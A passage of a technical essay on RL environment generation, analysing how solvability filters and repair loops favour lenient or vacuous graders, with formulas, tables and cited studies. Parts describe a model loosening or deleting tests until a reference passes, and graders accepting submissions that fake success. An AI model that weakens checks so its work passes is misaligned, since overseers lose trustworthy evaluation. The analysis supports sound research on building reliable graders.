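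If the reference and the grader are written separately, each from the instruction alone, neither writer can copy the other, but both can still make the same mistake, especially if they are the same model. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 problems from the AtCoder programming contests. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs of the test cases, its solutions passed them at a rate up to 40% higher than on the official cases. When it wrote only the inputs and correct solutions supplied the outputs, the pass rate was at most 5% higher than on the official cases.

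This comparison nearly separates the two defects. Inputs that miss the difficult cases make a grader loose, and wrong outputs make it encode a mistake. The much larger excess with model-written outputs suggests that shared mistakes mattered more than weak inputs. But the two figures are maxima and may come from different models or levels of difficulty, so their difference is not a reliable estimate.

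Privileged ground truth removes this problem if it is correct. A generator could choose the visitor counts first and build a log to match them, so nobody has to work out the answer. But in many pipelines a model also writes the ground truth. If the model that wrote the private section in Endless Terminals forgot to convert the times, a grader based on that section would expect the wrong counts, and a reference based on it would pass. Endless Terminals uses a solver instead of a reference, so it keeps the faulty task only if the solver makes the same mistake at least once.

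### Why separate writers fail on the same cases

Software engineers studied this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that writing the versions independently does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

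Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. For any fixed input, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². For an input X drawn at random from those that occur in use, Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, write the result as

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

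The first term is what independence would predict. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, leaving aside inputs that never occur. Dividing by the probability that one version fails gives

P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ(X)] + Var(θ(X)) / E[θ(X)]

Suppose nine in ten visits in a set of logs are ordinary, and writers mishandle each of these with probability 0.02. The tenth is a late-evening visit that falls on the next day in UTC, which they mishandle with probability 0.82. The average failure probability is 0.1, so if failures were independent, two writers would both fail on 1% of visits, but here they both fail on 6.8%. When the first writer fails on a visit, the second also fails with probability 0.68, because the visit was probably a late one.

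If the writers use different methods, A and B, the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

The covariance can be negative if one method does well on the inputs where the other often fails. If B mishandles late visits with probability 0.02 and ordinary ones with probability 0.109, its average is still 0.1, but A and B both fail on only about 0.4% of visits, fewer than if their failures were independent. This is the theoretical argument for using a different model to write the grader.

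The formula counts any two failures on the same input, even if the wrong answers differ. A grader that compares results exactly accepts a flawed reference only if the wrong answers match, so the formula gives an upper limit for such graders.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicted. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote using various models and three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, whereas independence predicted 115.

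Most of these failures had the same cause. Part of the specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. This mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different agent systems. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had some failures, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. If one program in such a pair had been the reference and the other had supplied the grader's expected results, the filter would probably not have detected the error.

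*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 contest-style problems. On average, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on ordinary tests, and 71.8% did so on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Near-miss submissions typically fail on edge cases, so shared mistakes are more common on the inputs that a grader must judge correctly to reject those submissions.

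Some of this correlation comes from differences in test difficulty, as the variance term predicts, because the chance baseline treats all tests in a group as equally hard. But programs from the same model shared more failures than programs from different models, and the gap was about twice as large on edge cases. Changing the prompt had almost no effect, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A pipeline that uses the same model to write both the reference and the grader may therefore gain little independence by changing the model's role and prompt.

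Better models may not solve the problem either. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which a model's most likely answer and 15 random samples are all wrong and all mean the same thing. As models got larger, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

If references behave the same way, a rises as models improve. A model that makes 20 variable errors and 10 self-consistent ones per 100 tasks will repeat at least a third of its errors on a second attempt. A better model that makes 5 variable errors and the same 10 self-consistent ones will repeat at least two thirds. The better model's filter removes fewer bad environments because fewer are detectable, and the 10 with self-consistent errors remain.

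Tan and colleagues used trivia and science questions, so the rates for code may differ. They also found that self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error. This compares only one pair of models, and the Llama model is much larger. Some mistakes are common to many models, as when the agents all drew the wrong circle.

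The solvability filter resembles back-to-back testing, in which software engineers run two versions of a program on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement. Popov and Littlewood warn that this cannot make each version more reliable without making the versions less diverse. Each round of corrections removes mistakes on which the two versions differ and leaves the mistakes they share.

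## Retrying and repairing until the reference passes

Many pipelines retry or repair an environment that fails the check. Some let the solver try again, and others edit the reference, the grader or another part of the environment and then repeat the check. Retries affect only which graders are kept, but a repair can make a sound grader lenient.

### More attempts at the same task

Suppose a solver makes k independent attempts, and one pass is enough to keep the environment. A sound grader fails an attempt with probability 1 − q. A partly lenient one fails it with probability (1 − q)(1 − f), because the attempt must be flawed and the grader must also catch the flaw. The pipeline discards the environment only if all k attempts fail, so

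P(kept | sound) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

P(kept | partly lenient) = 1 − [(1 − q)(1 − f)]^k

For a very hard task, with q = 0.01 and f = 0.1, this gives the first three columns below. The last column is for a task the solver can never do, where q = 0.

| Attempts | Sound kept | Partly lenient kept | Ratio | Partly lenient kept, impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.9% | 10.9 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 37.0% | 9.4 | 34.4% |
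| 16 | 14.9% | 84.2% | 5.7 | 81.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 1.6 | over 99.9% |

On the solvable task, retries weaken the bias. The lenient grader's chance of passing the filter soon approaches 100%, while the sound grader's chance keeps growing. With 100 attempts, the number DeepSeek's pipeline allows, most of the lenient grader's advantage is gone.

Retrying an impossible task only raises the chance that a lenient grader wrongly accepts it. Suppose the log in the visitor-counting task doesn't give its time zone, so nobody can work out the dates in UTC. A sound grader would reject every attempt, and the pipeline would discard the task. A partly lenient grader lets the task through 10% of the time after one attempt and 81.5% after 16.

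Real pools probably contain both very hard and impossible tasks. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates, half are very hard and half are impossible, and sound and partly lenient graders are equally common in each half. One attempt per task keeps about 5 tasks with lenient graders and almost none with sound ones. Sixteen attempts keep about 41 with lenient graders and 4 with sound ones. The lenient share falls slightly, from 95% to 92%, but a developer who trains on every surviving task gets eight times as many lenient graders.

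Requiring two passes instead of one makes the bias much worse on very hard tasks. With 16 attempts, q = 0.01 and f = 0.1, a sound grader records at least two passes 1.1% of the time, compared with 53% for a partly lenient one, so the ratio rises from 5.7 to about 49. CrossEnv's requirement of two successes in five attempts would have a similar effect on tasks this hard. It protects against a single lucky pass, but correct attempts at these tasks are also rare.

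These figures assume each attempt is independent. A solver that keeps making the same mistake gives the grader few new chances to accept a flawed submission. Graders also differ in which mistakes they miss. If half of the partly lenient graders accept 20% of this solver's flawed attempts and the other half accept none, the average f is still 0.1, but only 49% of them let the impossible task through in 16 attempts.

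### Fixing the reference or loosening the grader

In the visitor-counting task, suppose the reference does not convert the times and reports two visitors on 1 March, where a sound grader expects one. A model that has to make the check pass can do so with any of three edits. It can convert the times in the reference, which is the right repair. It can delete the comparison of counts, which makes the grader partly lenient. Or it can change the expected number to two, which makes the grader accept the wrong count and reject the correct one.

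Without its over-strict and vacuous graders, the pool of 100 used earlier has 40 sound and 20 partly lenient graders, and half of the references in each group are correct. A filter without repair keeps 20 sound and 18 lenient graders. If the pipeline instead repairs every failure, and half of the repairs to the 20 failing sound pairs loosen the grader, all 60 environments survive and 30 of them have lenient graders, including 10 that were sound before the repair.

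The lenient share among the survivors depends on q and on how often a repair loosens the grader:

| q | No repair | No repairs loosen | Half loosen | All loosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35.3% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 33.3% | 63.3% | 93.3% |

If every repair fixes the reference, the bias disappears because the pipeline keeps all the sound graders. At q = 0.1, repair lowers the share of lenient graders even when half of the repairs loosen the grader, because filtering without repair discards nearly all the sound graders. The number of lenient graders still rises, from about 16 to 38.

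The share of repairs that loosen the grader probably varies between rows and is highest on hard tasks. To fix the reference, the model has to solve a task it has just failed, whereas it can loosen a grader by deleting one line. At q = 0.1, repair does worse than no repair once more than 78% of the repairs loosen the grader.

One precaution is to finish revising the tests before running the reference. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminal-Lego, a pipeline that turns Stack Overflow questions into terminal tasks. A second language model reviews the generated tests, and its criticisms go into the next round of generation. The pipeline then runs the reference and keeps the task only if the reference earns a positive reward. Because the criticisms come from reading the tests, they don't push the model that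 rewrites the tests to make a particular solution pass.

The review may still push graders towards leniency. Yang and colleagues list five typical defects: tests that rerun the solution, assume brittle paths, omit imports, contain inconsistent fixed values or assert things that don't follow from the task. The last four mostly cause a grader to reject correct work. None of the five is a missing check, such as not comparing the visitor counts.

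### Deleting tests

The simplest way to loosen a grader is to delete a test. A submission must pass every test, so any submission that passed before the deletion still passes, and some that failed may now pass. Chambon and colleagues note this about their filter for programming-contest problems, and they limit deletion in several ways.

Their pipeline deletes a new correctness test if more than 20% of the human solutions that passed the original tests run out of time on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a wrong answer. The first rule can delete at most 25% of a problem's new tests, and the second at most 30% of those that remain. Together they can delete at most 47.5% of the new tests, and they start with the tests that reject the most solutions. The pipeline never deletes an original test.

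Deleting tests can also let wrong submissions pass again, so the pipeline runs the new suite on submissions known to be wrong. If more than 5% of them pass, it discards the problem. It also discards a problem that loses more than a quarter of its correct solutions or has fewer than five left. These checks are possible because contest problems come with many correct and incorrect human submissions. A generated environment often has only one reference solution and no wrong ones for checking whether the tests have become too lenient.

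A reference solution can fail because it has a bug or because the tests are flawed, and two problems that Chambon and colleagues inspected by hand show both cases. On the first, the new tests caught 26 wrong submissions that the original tests had accepted, and rejected three solutions labelled correct. All three had bugs, so a pipeline that deleted tests until every reference passed would have removed the tests that exposed them. On the second, the tests were at fault because their inputs were so large that only 12% of the correct solutions still passed, with most of the others running out of time.

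With a 40% threshold, the filter may delete a valid test if 45% of the solutions labelled correct share the bug it exposes. Chambon and colleagues acknowledge that solutions that fail together in large numbers may share a bug, and their pipeline drops problems that would need too many test deletions. They also warn that strict filtering can leave mostly easy problems whose original tests were already adequate.

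### Repairing the rest of the environment

Some repair loops test only whether the code runs. In *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a pipeline for generating game-like environments, coding agents edit the code until it passes syntax and execution tests or the repair budget runs out. Of 100 environments, 65 passed the later verification. One stage of that verification compares two language models and discards an environment if the weaker model consistently earns more reward. This can detect rewards that are close to random, but not a grader that is equally lenient with both models.

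*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tasks each stage of its pipeline removed. In each task, an agent trains a small predictive model, and a generated evaluator scores the model's predictions.

| Stage | Attempts allowed | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specifications | | 1,200 |
| Script that creates the data runs | up to 5 | 1,119 |
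| Evaluator runs on a dummy submission | up to 3 | 1,106 |
| Sanity check on the scores | none | 912 |

The two stages with retries together removed 94 tasks, and the sanity check removed 194. The stages test for different faults, so the retries may not explain the difference. But to pass the evaluator stage, an evaluator only has to run without errors on a file of random predictions, and many evaluators that grade poorly could do that.

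The pipeline trains several baseline models, from simple to sophisticated, and uses their scores as thresholds for partial rewards. The sanity check requires these thresholds to be in strict order and the highest to beat the dummy submission. If a bug makes a sophisticated baseline score below a simple one, the pipeline discards the task. However, the check does not compare the lower thresholds with the dummy's score, so random predictions could reach the three lower tiers, which are worth half of the total reward.

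A repair loop can also change the environment and leave the grader as it is. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates 500 websites with tasks such as placing an order. Each task has a completion check that reads the site's database, and a task counts as feasible if a search finds a sequence of actions that satisfies the check. Three rounds of repair raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 90.7%, and the final figure was 94.8%.

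The repairs add missing pages, buttons and form fields, correct inconsistent data and fix the rules for writing to the database. The listed repairs don't include editing the completion check, which avoids the most direct way of creating lenient graders. If a check requires a gift note and the checkout page has nowhere to write one, the pipeline can add the field.

The loop also limits selection for lenient checks. If a third of the completion checks had been lenient at the start and nearly 95% of all tasks became feasible, tasks with lenient checks could make up at most about 35% of the feasible ones. But the loop does not tighten checks that were lenient from the start. If a check only requires that some order exists, a search that buys the wrong product is enough for the task to count as feasible.

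Feasibility can also rise without people completing more of the tasks. With rule-based checks alone, the feasible share rose from 48.6% to 53.2%, but the human success rate fell from 36.9% to 27.2%. With the full method, the human success rate was 91.4%.

### When loosening is right

Developers have a good reason to let a pipeline loosen graders. Of the 52 environments that the filter discards from the full pool at q = 0.5, 30 have over-strict graders, and changing the grader is the right repair for those.

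Loosening the grader until the current reference passes is riskier. It can produce a sound grader only if the reference is correct, as it is in 15 of the 52 discarded environments. The reference is correct in 27 of about 34 discarded environments at q = 0.9, but in only 3 of about 70 at q = 0.1. Loosening the grader is therefore sensible on easy tasks but usually wrong on hard ones.

*CalibForge* (Meng, Chen et al., 2026) describes a case where changing the grader was clearly right. Its pipeline revises terminal tasks until a stronger model passes and a weaker one fails. One task was to fix the encryption in a password manager while keeping old entries readable. The stronger model encrypted all the sensitive fields together as one record. The grader rejected this valid solution because it required each field to be encrypted separately, which the task did not. The weaker model happened to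 use the layout the grader required and passed.

The authoring agent rewrote the grader to find the encrypted data wherever it was stored. The new grader accepts more layouts but keeps all the security requirements. It still tests that the program detects tampering, ties each encrypted entry to its context and can read the old vault.

Sometimes it is better to repair the instruction. Another task in the collection asked for the differences between two exports of a customer database, one of which had an extra column. Three models reported the new column as a change to a customer's record, while the grader counted it only as a change to the table's structure. Both readings were reasonable. The agent kept the grader's distinction and added a sentence to the instruction saying which fields to compare. Two of the three models then passed.

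Meng and colleagues report that 19% of candidates met the target on the first probe, 54% within five and 93% within twenty, and that the pipeline eventually kept 96%. They attribute the rise to revision, but repeated probing could produce much of it. If every probe had an independent 19% chance of success, 65% of candidates would succeed within five probes and over 98% within twenty, even if the revisions had no effect. Each solver makes only one attempt per round, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may vary between attempts.

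*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) measured on a larger scale what happens when a model loosens tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues whose tests come from the original developers' fixes. Two language models read each issue and its tests, and flagged 23% of the tasks because the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. For example, one flagged task asks for a date widget that doesn't crash when someone enters a very large year, but its test also requires the exact output "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions.

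Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests on the flagged tasks. Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 code changes that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Many of these were probably correct all along, though passing a looser test doesn't prove it.

For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu used tasks that neither model had flagged. When Claude was free to leave those tests alone, it changed none of them. When they forced it to loosen the tests, 29% of the code changes that had failed now passed, and most of these are probably wrong, since the tests had seemed fair. A repair loop that can't finish until the reference passes puts similar pressure on the model to loosen the tests whenever it can't fix the reference.

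## Measured grader errors before and after filtering

The calculations so far assume a mix of sound, lenient and over-strict graders. Two kinds of study measure the real mix, and their results seem to conflict. When researchers run model-written graders on solutions known to be right or wrong, most of the errors are false rejections, but in audits of finished pools of generated environments, the most common grader fault is leniency. A filter that favours lenient graders would produce this pattern, but there are several other possible explanations.

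### Graders written without a reference

Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench to test how well models write graders. For each of 222 tasks, an agent gets the same instruction and environment as a solver and writes a grader without seeing a reference solution. Yin and colleagues then run the grader on hidden submissions, about seven valid and 15 invalid per task and 4,993 in total. The valid submissions include alternative methods and harmless format changes. The invalid ones include partial work, near-misses, and attacks that fake signs of success or interfere with the grader. No solvability filter is applied beforehand, so the results describe graders as models write them.

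All 19 models wrote graders that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. These five include the highest and lowest value of each rate:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

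The averages come from an uneven distribution, because many graders reject every submission for their task. In the records of nine models, these graders caused 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. In a separate batch, GPT-6 Astra wrote 222 graders under each of four conditions, and 68 to 75 per condition (31% to 34%) rejected everything. The invented pool of 100 graders happens to have a similar share, with 30 that reject everything.

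The next table shows what happens to one of Astra's four sets of graders if a solvability filter removes those 68 to 75 and nothing else:

| | All 222 graders | Without those that reject everything |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions not accepted | 36.0% | 3–8% |
| Invalid solutions not rejected | 5.0% | 7–8% |
| Attacks accepted | 7.3% | about 11% |

Before filtering, graders reject valid solutions about seven times as often as they accept invalid ones. After filtering, the two rates are similar, although the remaining graders are unchanged. This suggests that a solvability filter largely removes graders that are too strict. Leniency would therefore account for a larger share of the errors in an audit of the remaining graders, even if every reference were correct.

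The filter would also change the mix of task types in the pool. Averaged over the 19 models, graders accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on tool-call tasks, where the grader checks which functions the agent called. They accepted 40.2% on code changes and 27.7% on tasks that change the state of an environment, such as a shop's database. If each reference were a typical valid solution, the filter would raise the share of tool-call tasks from 43% to about 65% and lower the share of state tasks from 36% to about 19%.

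A pipeline that writes its own references could still keep some graders that reject all the hidden solutions. Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 Astra graders that wrongly rejected valid work, and looked at the tests the agent had run while writing them. In eight cases, none of the agent's sample solutions passed completely, which is the problem a solvability filter tests for. One of these graders, for a customer-service task at a bank, had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless query, and it rejected all nine valid submissions.

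In the other eight cases, the agent's sample solutions passed because they happened to satisfy a rule that wasn't in the task. Two graders for a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib accepted changes in the folders where the agent had placed its sample fixes, but rejected all four valid submissions for changing files elsewhere. A pipeline that used such a sample as its reference would keep the grader. Yin and colleagues picked these 16 graders to explain failures, so the even split is weak evidence of how often each case occurs.

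A change that makes graders accept more valid work can also make them accept more invalid work. When Astra used more reasoning effort on the tool-call tasks, its graders accepted 63 more valid solutions and rejected none that they had accepted before. They also accepted 128 more invalid solutions and rejected only three that they had wrongly accepted before.

*Veritas* also reports that graders produced by models err mainly by rejecting correct solutions. It covers 268 tasks, 72 of them terminal tasks, from four benchmarks that score by execution. The wrong submissions include otherwise correct patches with one line missing and otherwise correct final states with one corrupted file. The two papers share three authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

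The procedure in *Veritas* also favours strict graders. If a new grader crashes or accepts a submission known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the model gets one chance to rewrite the grader. The pipeline has no correct solution to test at that stage, so it doesn't catch graders that reject correct work. This bias is close to the opposite of a solvability filter's, which favours lenient graders.

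### Audits of generated terminal environments

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to generate about 14,600 terminal environments and deliberately didn't check whether any model could solve them. They saw no need for a separate check because their training algorithm already discards groups of attempts that all get the same reward. During training, their 9-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on roughly 40% of the tasks it sampled.

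In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) audited this pool, called TMax, and two others, TermiGen and TerminalTraj. A GPT-5.4 judge read each environment's instruction, grader and container recipe, without running them, and chose one of eight verdicts. "Clean" means the instruction is clear, a correct solution passes and the grader actually checks the answer. "Too weak" means a submission could pass without solving the task, for instance because the grader checks only the output's format.

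| Pool | Clean | Grader too weak |
|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% |

One TMax task with a weak grader asks the agent to repair the settings of several services and to write a script that produces a report from them. The grader looks for text such as "LISTEN_PORT=9001" anywhere in a settings file, so it would miss an older conflicting line. It also checks the lines of the finished report but never runs the script.

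TMax, the pool without a solver check, has the smallest share of weak graders. According to Ivison and colleagues, TermiGen and TerminalTraj validated their tasks by having a teacher model generate solutions. If those pipelines kept only tasks the teacher passed, the ranking matches the expected bias toward lenient graders.

The filter alone probably doesn't explain differences this large. There are about 1.1 weak graders for each clean one in TMax, 5.1 in TermiGen and 20.4 in TerminalTraj, so the odds of a weak grader are 4.5 and 18 times as high in the latter two as in TMax. If the teacher's solutions are correct with probability q, a filter that checks one solution per task can multiply these odds by at most 1/q, the factor for vacuous graders. For the filter alone to produce the differences from the same starting mix, the teacher's solutions could be correct at most 22% of the time in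 TermiGen and 6% in TerminalTraj. If the teacher had several attempts per task, these rates would have to be even lower.

Weak graders evidently reject some flawed work, so the rates would also have to be lower. When Ivison and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 250 TerminalTraj tasks, it passed 54% of its attempts. If the 67% of graders labelled too weak accepted everything, it would have passed at least 67%.

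It is also unclear how many TermiGen tasks a teacher had solved. Ivison and colleagues count 3,556 tasks in the release, while Li and colleagues list 3,291 recorded runs, so at least 265 tasks have no recorded run. Some of these may never have passed a solver check.

The pools differ in other ways that could affect the graders. TerminalTraj builds its tasks from code repositories, and over 60% of the tasks are software engineering. TermiGen uses several agents to write and validate tasks from seed prompts. TMax spreads its tasks evenly over nine domains and specifies a kind of grader for each task, such as a comparison with a reference program on random inputs. Specifying the kind of grader could well produce stronger graders than letting the model choose.

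The comparison therefore fits the predicted bias but is weak evidence for it. The TMax figure is more informative on its own, because it shows that the generator wrote a large share of weak graders before any solvability filter could favour them.

### How much the labels depend on the judge

Ivison and colleagues later audited TMax themselves, using the same eight verdicts and a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Their audit classified 11,160 of 14,601 graders (76.4%) as too weak, compared with 40.4% in the earlier audit, and 1,125 environments (7.7%) as clean, compared with 35.8%. Another 10.9% of environments leaked the answer in files the agent could read.

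Changing the judge moved the share of weak graders by 36 points on essentially the same pool, which is more than the largest gap between pools under the GPT-5.4 judge (27 points). The GPT-5.4 judge may still rank the three pools correctly if it applies the same standard to all of them, but the absolute figures depend heavily on how strict the judge is.

To test GPT-5.4's verdicts, Yao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 120 TMax environments, 15 from each of the eight verdicts, without showing it GPT-5.4's choices. The two models chose the same verdict for 22.5% of the environments. Random verdicts would match 12.5% of the time, because each of GPT-5.4's verdicts covers an eighth of the sample.

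Yao and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to environments with several faults. A grader that contains a fixed expected answer may be too weak and also contradict the instruction, and each judge could name only one fault. For training, they consider the difference between clean and defective environments more important:

| GPT-5.4's verdict | Claude: clean | Claude: defective |
|---|---|---|
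| Clean (15) | 6 | 9 |
| Defective (105) | 11 | 94 |

The models agree on 100 of the 120 environments, or 83.3%. Because both call most of the sample defective, two judges who assigned labels at random at the same rates would agree 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.28.

The models agree much more often on defective environments than on clean ones. Claude confirmed 94 of the 105 defective environments but only 6 of the 15 clean ones, and Yao and colleagues conclude that their clean rates may be too high. The comparison has no separate figure for "too weak", the label that matters for the filter's bias.

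Even a correct "too weak" label doesn't measure f, the probability that the grader accepts a flawed reference. The judges also apply the label to a grader that runs a program only on fixed inputs, because an agent could print the expected output without doing the work. If the visitor-counting task asked for a program, a grader that ran it on a single log would deserve the label. But a reference that didn't convert the times would still get the wrong counts for that log and fail. Such a grader is open to cheating but has little advantage in a solvability filter, because the writer of the reference is normally trying to solve the task.

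### What later review rejects after the reference passes

Two pipelines review their environments again after the reference has passed, which could reveal grader errors that the filter missed. But both reviews mainly check for graders that are too strict.

Shen and colleagues require every test to fail on the untouched environment and to pass after the reference has run. Models then attempt the surviving tasks. If every attempt at a task fails, a separate judge reads the instruction, the tests, the failure counts and the logs, and classifies the task as too hard or badly designed. The judge classified 94 tasks, around 2%, as badly designed, and the pipeline discarded them. One was the archiving task, whose tests required particular names that the instruction never mentioned.

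Shen and colleagues had earlier asked the agent that wrote each task to check its own instruction for ambiguity. They report that this consistently failed because the agent had just written the tests and the solution and took its own conventions for granted. The separate judge does not have that history, and it sees how independent attempts failed.

We can infer almost nothing about lenient graders from the 2% figure. A task reaches the judge only if all attempts fail, and a lenient grader makes that less likely. If a grader accepts one flawed attempt in five, five flawed attempts will all fail only 33% of the time. Even then, the judge has to choose between "too hard" and "design flaw", and it checks for reasons good work might have failed.

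Li and colleagues use a pipeline that lengthens existing terminal tasks over 15 rounds, and they distinguish two stages. A task is "oracle-passed" when its reference solution passes the grader in a fresh container. It is "accepted" only if everything the grader checks also appears in the instruction or can be worked out from the files. In each round, 1,000 seed tasks yielded between 498 and 572 new tasks.

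This yield doesn't show how many tasks failed the second stage. Li and colleagues report 37,484 accepted tasks and a training pool of the same size, which they describe as the first round's tasks plus the oracle-passed tasks from the later rounds. Either the second stage rejected almost nothing after the first round, or the paper uses "accepted" and "oracle-passed" loosely.

The acceptance rule rejects a grader that checks something the instruction doesn't require, but not one that fails to check something the instruction does require. In Li and colleagues' samples, the second fault became less severe between the first round and the last. The share of tasks in the group with the weakest coverage of the instruction fell from 32.8% to 1.2%, and the share in the group with the strongest coverage rose from 14.3% to 38.0%. That still leaves about three in five tasks outside the strongest group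 after the reference has passed. The pipeline does check for shortcuts and leaked answers, but before it runs the reference.

### Why the two pictures differ

The hidden-case tests measure how often graders make wrong decisions, while the audits measure how many graders are flawed. After graders that reject everything were removed, the Astra graders failed to reject 7% to 8% of invalid submissions, or about one of the 15 in each task. Every grader might miss one submission, in which case a strict judge could call them all too weak, or one grader in 14 might accept everything while the rest make no mistakes. Because the same average is compatible with almost any share of lenient graders, the rejection rates in VerifierBench do not contradict the audits.

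Reading a grader also reveals different faults from running it. A judge can detect that a grader never compares the visitor counts, and it can propose a false submission that nobody has tried. It is less likely to detect that an assumption about a tool or a data format will make the grader fail on every valid submission. In one TMax task, the grader's expected value for a probability was 0.664815, while the formula in the instruction gives 0.664799. The difference exceeded the grader's tolerance, so a correct answer got no reward. Yao and colleagues give four more such cases, which they found by inspecting agents' attempts.

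The conditions under which models write the graders probably matter more. In VerifierBench, the agent has to work out what a correct result looks like, and if it gets this wrong, the grader may reject all valid work. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two graders for the same shop task, each with different agent software. In the first case, the agent carried out the required exchange of goods and stored the resulting database state, and its grader accepted all nine valid submissions. In the second, the agent never managed to run the exchange but wrote a grader that relied on replaying it, and that grader accepted none. Both graders rejected all eight invalid submissions.

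When a pipeline writes the task, the answer and the grader together, the grader is less likely to reject everything, because its expected result can come from the same plan as the task. There is also less pressure to make the grader thorough, because a correct answer passes both a loose check and a careful one.

Li and colleagues compared writing the instruction first with building the reference solution first and then fitting the grader and instruction to it. When each round started again from the original seed tasks, an average of 41.8% of candidates passed validation with the instruction first and 65.9% with the solution first. When each round built on the previous one, the figures were 55.0% and 74.1%. They interpret the gain as better consistency, but part of it may come from mistakes carried over from the reference solution into the grader, which would also raise the pass rate. The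 experiment covered three rounds and few candidates.

The kind of task may also contribute. The audited pools contain only terminal tasks, while Yin and colleagues removed all 37 terminal tasks from their benchmark because the original graders were faulty. But *Veritas* includes terminal tasks and still finds mostly false rejections, so the kind of task can't be the whole explanation.

The measurements suggest that a solvability filter's effect depends on the pipeline. If a model writes graders without a reference, about a third of them may reject everything, and the filter helps greatly by removing them. The filter may find fewer such graders to remove, and keep many more weak ones, when a model writes the whole environment at once.

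### Comparing what the filter keeps and drops

Measuring the bias directly requires one pool of environments, labels for all the graders, and a record of which environments the filter kept. Yao and colleagues came close to this. After their audit, they had GPT-5.4 attempt each clean TMax environment twice and dropped those where both attempts failed. This reduced about 5,150 clean environments to about 3,500, so roughly 68% of the graders labelled clean passed the filter. They did not run the solver on environments with weak graders, so there is no pass rate for weak graders to compare with this figure.

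The 68% pass rate among environments with clean graders limits how large the bias could be in that pool with that solver. Even if every environment with a weak grader passed, the odds of a weak grader against a clean one would rise by a factor of about 1.5 (1/0.68), and weak graders would go from 53% to 62% of the two groups combined. Researchers could measure the actual bias by running the same two attempts on a random sample of the roughly 5,800 environments with weak graders. If 80% of those passed, about 200 environments from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

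That would be a cheap first test, but GPT-5.4 would be both judge and solver, and its labels would still come from reading code. A more reliable experiment would have these steps:

1. Generate several hundred environments with one pipeline. Save every version of each grader, including the versions before any repair.
2. Ask people who have seen neither the grader nor the filter's result to write several correct solutions and several near-misses for each task. The correct solutions should use different methods.
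3. Run each grader on all of these submissions, and label it sound, partly lenient, vacuous or over-strict.
4. Decide separately whether each reference is correct, again without looking at the filter's result.
5. Run the filter on the whole pool, once with the stored reference and once with a solver model, and record every attempt.
6. Compare the shares of sound and lenient graders that pass, separately for easy and hard tasks.

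The fourth step gives q, so researchers could compare the result with the formula's prediction. It also shows how often a grader accepts its own flawed reference. If the grader accepts flawed references more often than other flawed solutions, the reference and the grader share mistakes. Separating tasks by difficulty matters because lenient graders may be more common on hard tasks, where the solver fails more often. A comparison over the whole pool could then make the filter look unbiased even if it favours lenient graders at every level of difficulty.

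A small sample is enough to detect a large bias. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.8, the filter keeps 50% of sound graders and 90% of partly lenient ones, so about 17 graders of each kind would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. With q = 0.9 and the same f, the filter keeps 90% and 98%, and the same chance would require about 135 of each.

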